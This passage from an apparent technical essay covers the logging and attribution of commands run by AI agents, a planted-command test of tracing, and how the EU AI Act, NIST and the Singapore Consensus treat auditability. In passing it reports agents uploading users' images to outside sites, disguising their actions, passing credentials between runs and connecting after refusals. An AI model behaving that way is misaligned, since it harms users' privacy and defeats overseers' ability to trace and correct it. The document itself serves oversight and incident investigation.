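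The argument for deleting transcripts is that they contain whatever people gave the agent, including private text. A user who deletes a conversation reasonably expects the company not to keep a second copy in a log. The longer the company keeps logs, the more a thief or a careless employee can expose. Searching old logs also exposes private text to models and investigators, and most of the users who provided that text had nothing to do with any incident.

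Deleting logs doesn't always protect users. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. In 53 instances found so far, the agents had posted images from users to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI has worked with the hosts to remove most of the content. If it had deleted the record of what its agents uploaded, those images could have stayed online with nobody able to find them.

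The conflict is much smaller for some records than for others. Anthropic's evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so keeping those transcripts for years would have little effect on its customers' privacy. The label "research" doesn't reliably identify such records, however, since OpenAI's 53 cases came from a research environment. An organization needs to record which runs received data from users.

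For runs that handled personal data, one option is to search each month's transcripts just before deleting them and keep only those the search flags. This limits how much personal data accumulates, but it also deletes the records of any incident the search wasn't designed to find. A search in June that looked only for security breaches would have missed posts on a public wiki, and no later search could have found them.

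It makes more sense to keep the short log entries for years after deleting the full text. If they include each action's destination and outcome, a later search could still filter by destination, and the owner of an affected system could still learn when something happened. In the Medicare portal case, such entries could have shown the refusals and the connection that followed, but not that the agent was researching medical spending.

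The organization can encrypt the full text with a separate key for each user. When a user asks for deletion, the organization destroys that user's key, which makes every copy of the text encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in backups and write-once storage. This works only if the organization knows whose data it is storing. In the upload example, the transcript belongs to Dana, but `customers.csv` contains other people's details. If one of those customers asks for deletion, the organization would have to redact that customer's details from any copies in the transcript instead of destroying Dana's key. It could keep the entry showing that run `r-4471` sent a file of 48,213 bytes to `files.example.com`.

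## Testing the logging and judging whether it is adequate

One missing field can make a command untraceable, even if an organization keeps every record described so far. Lena's trace would have stopped at `node-31` if the host hadn't logged which container held which address. An organization can find such gaps before an incident by planting harmless commands in workspaces and asking investigators to trace them without telling them the source.

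### Planting the commands

Someone outside the investigation team coordinates the test.

1. The coordinator lists the active workspaces from the job scheduler or the cloud provider's bill. The log store is a bad source for this list, because a workspace that nobody logs would be missing from it.
2. The coordinator draws 50 workspaces at random and picks a random time for each.
3. In each workspace, the agent runs a harmless command with a unique marker. It could create an empty file with a random number in its name, then request a page from a test server that the organization owns.
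4. The coordinator writes down each workspace, run, time and marker, and gives a hash of this list to someone else so that nobody can change the answers later.
5. The investigators receive what a real alert would contain, such as a time, an outgoing address and a destination.
6. They name a workspace and the records that led them to it, or answer that they can't tell.

The agent has to issue the command itself, which the coordinator can arrange by adding the command to the agent's assigned task. If the coordinator typed it, the transcript would contain no tool call, and the test would skip one of the joins.

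The marker is a unique number that lets the coordinator check which layers recorded the command. The investigators shouldn't receive it, because they could use it to find the command with a single search, and real unauthorized commands don't come with a marker.

Some of the commands should run inside scripts, through a second agent or under a shared account, because records often can't be linked in those cases. It also helps to add a few alerts that came from no workspace, for example from a test credential used on an outside machine. Otherwise, investigators will learn that the right answer is always on the list. The coordinator should score these alerts separately from the 50.

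Investigators should know that such tests take place, but they should treat every alert as real until the coordinator says otherwise. A team that is used to planted commands could let real misbehaviour continue, as OpenAI's responders did after the port sweep in June 2026. The coordinator also has to be reachable at any hour, or an investigator may stop a long run because of a test that involved only an empty file.

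*AGENTSAFE* proposes a similar way to test an agent's safeguards before deployment. It turns categories of risk into repeatable scenarios, measures outcomes such as detection latency, containment and remaining harm, and combines the results into one score. It also names weak attribution as a gap in existing frameworks, but none of those three measures would show whether anyone could find the source of a command. A single score is also a poor way to report a test of logging, because good results on other measures could hide wrong attributions.

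### Five measures

The results below are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded at each layer | Commands with a record at that layer, divided by commands that should have left one | Transcript 50/50, process records 47/50, proxy 50/50, test server 50/50 |
| Traced to the right workspace | Correct answers divided by planted commands | 46/50 = 92% |
| Traced to the wrong workspace | Wrong answers divided by planted commands | 1/50 = 2% |
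| Time to attribution | Time from receiving the alert to naming the right workspace | Median 35 minutes |
| Alerts per confirmed incident | Alerts investigated in ordinary work, divided by incidents confirmed in the same period | 18/8 ≈ 2.3 |

The denominator for the first measure should include only the commands that each layer should have recorded. A command that only deletes a local file should leave nothing in the proxy log, so its absence there isn't a failure. In this example, every command contacted the test server and should appear in all four layers. If the three missing process records belong to the three commands that nobody could trace, the organization knows to repair its process logging.

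The median time to solve a case can mislead if it leaves out the cases investigators gave up on, because a team that abandons every difficult case after ten minutes would look very fast. Counting each unsolved or wrongly solved case as longer than the longest successful one avoids this, and the median can still be calculated as long as investigators correctly solve more than half of the cases.

The number of alerts per confirmed incident must be measured during ordinary operation, because in a test the coordinator decides how many commands to plant. This number shows whether staff can keep up, but a detector that misses nearly everything can also score well, so the number needs to be considered together with the detection rate. The coordinator can estimate the detection rate for planted commands by recording which ones triggered a real alert before the investigators received the prepared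 one.

### Why wrong answers count separately

Investigators who can't trace a command know they haven't found the source, so they can widen the search, watch for a repeat or restrict every workspace that might be involved. If they trace it to the wrong source, they close the case. The organization then stops a harmless run, perhaps blames Dana for something she didn't do, and leaves the real source running.

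If the organization measures only correct answers, it also rewards guessing. Suppose the investigators had narrowed each of the three unsolved cases to two equally likely workspaces. Guessing would get 1.5 of them right on average:

$$\frac{46 + 1.5}{50} = 95\% \text{ correct}, \qquad \frac{1 + 1.5}{50} = 5\% \text{ wrong}$$

The headline figure rises from 92% to 95%, but the expected share of wrong answers more than doubles. How often a named workspace is the right one matters more to anyone about to act on an attribution, and that share falls from 98% (46 out of 47) to 95%.

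### How much 50 commands can show

Another random 50 commands would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate that uncertainty for a share. With $\hat p = 0.92$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.890 \pm 0.078$$

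or about 81% to 97%. The simpler formula taught in most introductory courses works badly near 100%. For a perfect score of 50 out of 50, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at 93%.

An organization that wants to trace at least 90% of commands therefore can't conclude that it does so from tracing 46 out of 50. At the same success rate, it would need to test about 900 commands to raise the lower end of the interval to 90%. People can't investigate that many by hand, but a program that performs the routine joins could try to trace them all, and investigators could work through a smaller sample.

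The share of wrong answers is even less certain. One in 50 is 2%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 10.5%.

These intervals assume that the commands succeed or fail independently. If 10 of the 50 ran on one host with a broken clock, all 10 might fail together, and the test would provide less information than 50 independent commands would. The coordinator can reduce this problem by spreading the commands over many hosts and days.

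### Why planted commands may be easier to trace

The interval also doesn't account for how well planted commands represent real ones, and there are several reasons to expect real ones to be harder to detect.

Some agents in the AISI and Hugging Face cases tried to disguise what they had done, which an agent running a planted command has no reason to do. Agents in the Hugging Face case also passed credentials and instructions between runs, while a planted command usually has one effect at one time.

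In a test, investigators also get the planted alert soon after the command, when all the records still exist. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI found in old logs had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. Investigators in a test also know that they are expected to find a source in their own organization, whereas OpenAI had little reason before 20 July to look for Hugging Face's intruder among its own agents.

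A real intrusion may also be easier to trace than a planted command in some ways. It can leave thousands of actions, and the agent's reasoning may explain them, while a planted command leaves a handful of records and is unrelated to the rest of the task. Still, I expect missing records and concealment to matter more in the worst cases, so I would treat 92% as optimistic.

The coordinator can make the test more realistic by holding back some alerts for several months, so that the investigators must work with the records that are left. Withholding one layer, such as the transcripts, would show how many commands the investigators can still trace without it. The organization can also give the records of an old, solved incident to people who never worked on it.

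### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, NIST's controls and the 2026 Singapore Consensus give an organization little help in choosing a pass mark, because none of them sets a minimum share of commands that investigators must trace correctly.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring once it is on the market, and let the organization using it monitor its operation.

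The high-risk category covers AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It also covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Running shell commands doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, so Dana's coding agent would probably fall outside the category, while an agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall within it.

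These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

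The Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Six months would have been long enough to preserve the transcripts in both Australian cases. But the rule applies to logs that the AI system generates, and it isn't clear that these include a router's address translations or a proxy's traffic log. A deployer might keep every transcript for six months but delete the network records after a day, and then be unable to match an alert to the right transcript.

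A system that can't attribute commands could plausibly comply with Article 12, which specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the period of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record, and advises basing the decision on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Logging 40 agents under one account would be hard to defend if that assessment treats unauthorized commands as a serious risk, but if it doesn't mention them, the text of Article 12 gives little basis for objecting.

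*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of the law, under which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The incidents above fit that argument well, but regulators may not accept this reading of the law.

### NIST's audit controls

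NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards, including a group on audit and accountability. US federal agencies, apart from national security ones, must follow it by law, according to MSSP Alert's *NIST widens security privacy framework beyond federal government*. NIST also intends it for voluntary use by companies, universities, and state and local governments.

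Control AU-3, as reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires a record to contain the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. An entry that names only the account `docs-upload` arguably meets this requirement, since the account is a subject associated with the event. A system in which 40 agents share one account could therefore satisfy AU-3 even if its logs don't show which agent acted.

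AU-10 is much more demanding because it requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed certain actions. That wording suits agents well, but each organization chooses which actions the control covers. A system that can't attribute commands would fail if the organization included them, but the organization could list contract signatures and leave out shell commands.

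Other controls also leave such choices to the organization. AU-6 requires it to review its audit records but lets it decide how often, and AU-8 lets it decide how precise its timestamps must be. NIST's examples for AU-8 are synchronization within hundreds or tens of milliseconds. In the earlier example with 1,200 agents, a clock difference of up to 200 milliseconds in either direction would still leave 24 candidates for one request. Clocks that meet the organization's own standard could therefore be too imprecise to identify a run by time alone.

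NIST SP 800-171, a separate standard for protecting certain government information on outside organizations' systems, used to state the goal more directly. According to CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, its second revision required that individual users' actions could be "uniquely traced to those users". The corresponding requirement in the third revision lists the contents of a record instead. A record's contents are easier to check, but the planted-command test measures something closer to the old goal. The old wording also had a gap for agents, because an action that an agent took with Dana's login would trace uniquely to Dana.

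The main catalogue's latest release, from August 2025, doesn't close that gap. In the audit group, NIST updated only the lists of related controls.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists auditability as one of ten principles. Under this principle, authorized people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

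Developers are expected to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, including rejected plans, and deployers are expected to protect the logs and connect them to alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating system has to keep the audit trail coherent. This requirement addresses the broken link between Dana's planning agent and `docs-agent`.

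The Consensus is not binding. A system that can't attribute commands to individual agents would struggle to meet the auditability principle in substance, because nobody can reconstruct a chain of decisions without knowing which agent made each decision. However, traceable identity is a separate principle, and the report sets no test for either principle. An organization could log a great deal under shared accounts and claim to follow the auditability principle, and no authority would check the claim.

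*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability and auditability as requiring mechanisms for reconstructing actions and assigning them to responsible actors or components. A planted-command test directly checks whether actions can be assigned in this way, at least as far as the workspace.

### Questions for an outside reviewer

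An organization could pass a document review under any of these texts without ever having traced a command. A reviewer should therefore ask for test results and ideally choose some of the planted commands.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the logs cover every workspace? | The scheduler's or cloud provider's list of runs, compared with the runs in the log store |
| Does each layer record what it should? | Planted commands recorded and missed at each layer |
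| Can investigators find the source, and how often do they name the wrong one? | The coordinator's sealed list and the investigators' dated answers, with intervals for both shares |
| How long does a trace take? | Times for all planted commands, including the unsolved ones |
| Can staff keep up with the alerts? | Alerts and confirmed incidents for a recent month, with the detection rate for planted commands |
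| Could an agent or administrator change the records? | An attempt to alter a test entry, and a check against a hash stored elsewhere |
| Do the records last long enough? | A successful trace of a command planted at least six months earlier |
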